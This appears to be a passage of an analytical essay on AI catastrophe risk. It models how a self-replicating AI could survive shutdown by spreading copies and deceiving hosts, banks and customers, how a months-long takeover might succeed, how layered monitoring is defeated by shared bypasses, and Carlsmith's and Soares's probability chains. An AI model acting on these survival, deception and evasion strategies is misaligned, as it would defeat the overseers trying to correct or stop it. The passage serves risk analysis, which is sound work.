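An AI whose only goal was to survive could be much less reliable. The post assumes that an hour of human work would take an AI $17.60 of computing, while a person charges $150. At the human rate, the AI would cover its computing costs if customers paid for 12% of its work. In practice, customers who received bad work would leave, and the AI would have to keep finding new ones. It would also have trouble selling work to employers as demanding as Epoch AI, whose standard no model met in Hong's test. Short jobs with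 clear results would probably suit it better than the week-long jobs in the calculation.

Starting the business is harder than running it. The writer treated the start as a 160-hour plan, which has a 16% chance of succeeding on one attempt and an 83% chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts. This calculation assumes that a failure only takes time and never prevents another attempt. If each failure had a 10% chance of ending the effort, the chance of success within ten attempts would be 62%.

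Once it was running, the AI's survival would depend on how fast it gained and lost copies. Suppose that, on average, each copy lasts four months and sets up another every two months. In the simplest model of population growth, the chance that one copy's line of descendants dies out is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, which here is one half. If the AI starts with five copies, all five lines die out only about 3% of the time, even though every copy eventually fails. But if copies are lost faster than they are replaced, the AI is certain to die out, however many it starts with.

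This calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If they all use the same hosting company or stolen payment details, one investigation could remove them all. The AI could spread them more widely, but it would have more accounts to maintain and more people to deceive.

The writer concluded that a self-supporting AI would be mostly a nuisance until it could carry out longer plans. That seems right for direct harm, but such an AI could keep buying access to better models, and it would be hard to shut down. It would also have a low d for anything else it attempted. A month-long plan with a 16% chance of success is much more dangerous if the AI can survive failing nine times out of ten.

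### A takeover that meets resistance

A takeover lasting months would require the most reliability. If an AI worked nonstop at five times human speed for 26 weeks, it would do about 22,000 hours of human work, or 11 years for one employee. An AI with a 40-hour horizon would have no realistic chance of completing an unbroken plan of that length. Even a six-week plan at that speed would succeed less than once in 700 million attempts if κ is 0.7. The AI would have to divide the work into parts, correct its mistakes and revise its plans as Cortés did.

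The AI's chance of making a mistake would then matter less than its chance of making one it could not survive. To have a 50% chance of lasting 26 weeks, it would have to keep the risk of a fatal setback below about 2.6% a week, and to have a 90% chance, below 0.4%. If the risk were 10% a week, it would last 26 weeks only 6.5% of the time.

The weekly risk would probably change. If it began at 10% and halved every four weeks as the AI gained allies and computers, the AI would survive 44% of the time. Most of the risk to the AI would come in the first two months, so an early response by its opponents would be much more effective than the same response later. If its opponents responded faster than it grew, the weekly risk would rise instead.

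Secrecy could not last through a long struggle, because the AI would eventually have to use its power in ways people noticed. It would then need to keep its computers powered, keep its human helpers and respond to enemies who knew what it was. Coup plotters avoid most of this by keeping the open attempt short, which probably helps explain why they succeed about half the time. An AI might try the same approach by gaining influence quietly and acting openly only near the end, but then its plan would depend on a few steps it could not repeat.

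The table compares what the three kinds of danger demand.

| | One irreversible act | Self-supporting AI | Takeover against resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Hours to weeks of preparation and one decisive step | No end date | Months |
| Secrecy | Until the act | From customers, banks and hosting companies for as long as it runs | Until it has to use its power openly |
| Recovery | From failed preparations, but not from a failed act | From losing copies, accounts and customers | From open defeats while opponents adapt |

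The record of large human projects is most reassuring about a takeover and least reassuring about a single act that needs little preparation. A self-supporting AI is somewhere in between. It is more like a small business than a nuclear plant, and a business can make many mistakes without closing.

### Early tests and layers of defence

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI would get far enough to attempt a takeover. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change the world. They accept that capabilities may keep growing, but argue that people can limit how much power an AI system gets. Organisations normally want to see a system do well at less important decisions before they let it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole the paperclips or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before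 they put it in charge of a factory.

This is a good argument about AIs that misunderstand their instructions in obvious ways, but a weaker one about AIs that behave well until they have more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AIs to look for signs of it. Testing can also be dangerous. Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before anyone had given the agents an important job.

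Further layers of defence include giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. If an AI had to get past five independent layers that each stopped 80% of attempts, it would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. But this estimate applies the p^n formula to the defence, so it too relies on the assumption of independence. If one AI in 20 had found a way past all five layers, such as a stolen administrator's password, at least 5% of the AIs would get through.

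The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that people can control advanced AI adequately without making sure it shares their aims. It also objects to their calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question, much as better measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth. But the risk from AI, unlike the asteroid's path, can change while researchers study it, because developers keep building more capable systems.

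### One chain or many routes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of conditions to estimate the risk itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six conditions by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones held:

1. People can build AI systems that have advanced abilities and can plan strategically, at a reasonable cost: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
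3. Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses almost all its power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

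Most of these conditions concern what people build and how the systems turn out. Whether an AI can carry out a long plan matters mainly for the fifth. Someone reassured by the human record might halve the probability of that condition from 40% to 20%, which would lower the total from 5% to 2.6%, while someone who thought AI plans would usually work might double it to 80%, which would raise the total to 10%. That difference matters, but people disagree at least as much about the other conditions.

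Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls a common misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". He says people who list many stages tend to make three mistakes. They adjust their estimates for later stages too little when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. They also overlook ways to reach the same outcome that skip some stages.

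Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump would win the nomination about 2% of the time. But if he survived the first few stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than he was in 2015. An 80% chance at each stage would have given him a 26% chance of the nomination. Trump won the nomination, but one surprising result cannot show that the original estimate was unreasonable.

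Carlsmith's method avoids the crudest form of the first mistake, because each probability assumes that the earlier conditions are met. The result is still sensitive to small amounts of excess caution at each step. If we halve the doubt at every step, so that 40% becomes 70% and 80% becomes 90%, the total rises from 5% to 29%. Nobody can judge these probabilities accurately enough to rule out errors of that size.

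Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which Yudkowsky is also associated, applies the chain argument to good outcomes instead of disasters. He argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that a good outcome requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, the organisations that build AI have to use the solution, and the wider world has to give them the chance. A failure in any of these could lead to disaster. If there were three such requirements, each with an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of a good outcome would be only 34%.

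Yudkowsky's warning also applies to this list, because dividing safety into stages can exaggerate the danger, just as dividing danger into stages can understate it. A world that had solved the technical problem might also have careful companies and governments, which would make the other requirements easier to meet. People might also recover from failing to meet one of them. Soares still has a good reason to expect more than one way for things to go wrong.

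Any particular AI plan may have a low chance of success because several steps all have to work. The overall chance of disaster may still be higher, because an AI may have several plans and there may be many AIs. If ten plans each had an independent 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. If the same obstacle blocked all ten in 95% of cases, that chance would stay at 5%.

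The obstacles that matter most are therefore the ones the routes share. Repairing a flaw in one program may close only one route, and an AI that can write new attacks quickly may soon find another. Cutting off the AI's computers would close every route that needs it to keep running, but would not stop an organism already released or people who no longer need the AI's help.
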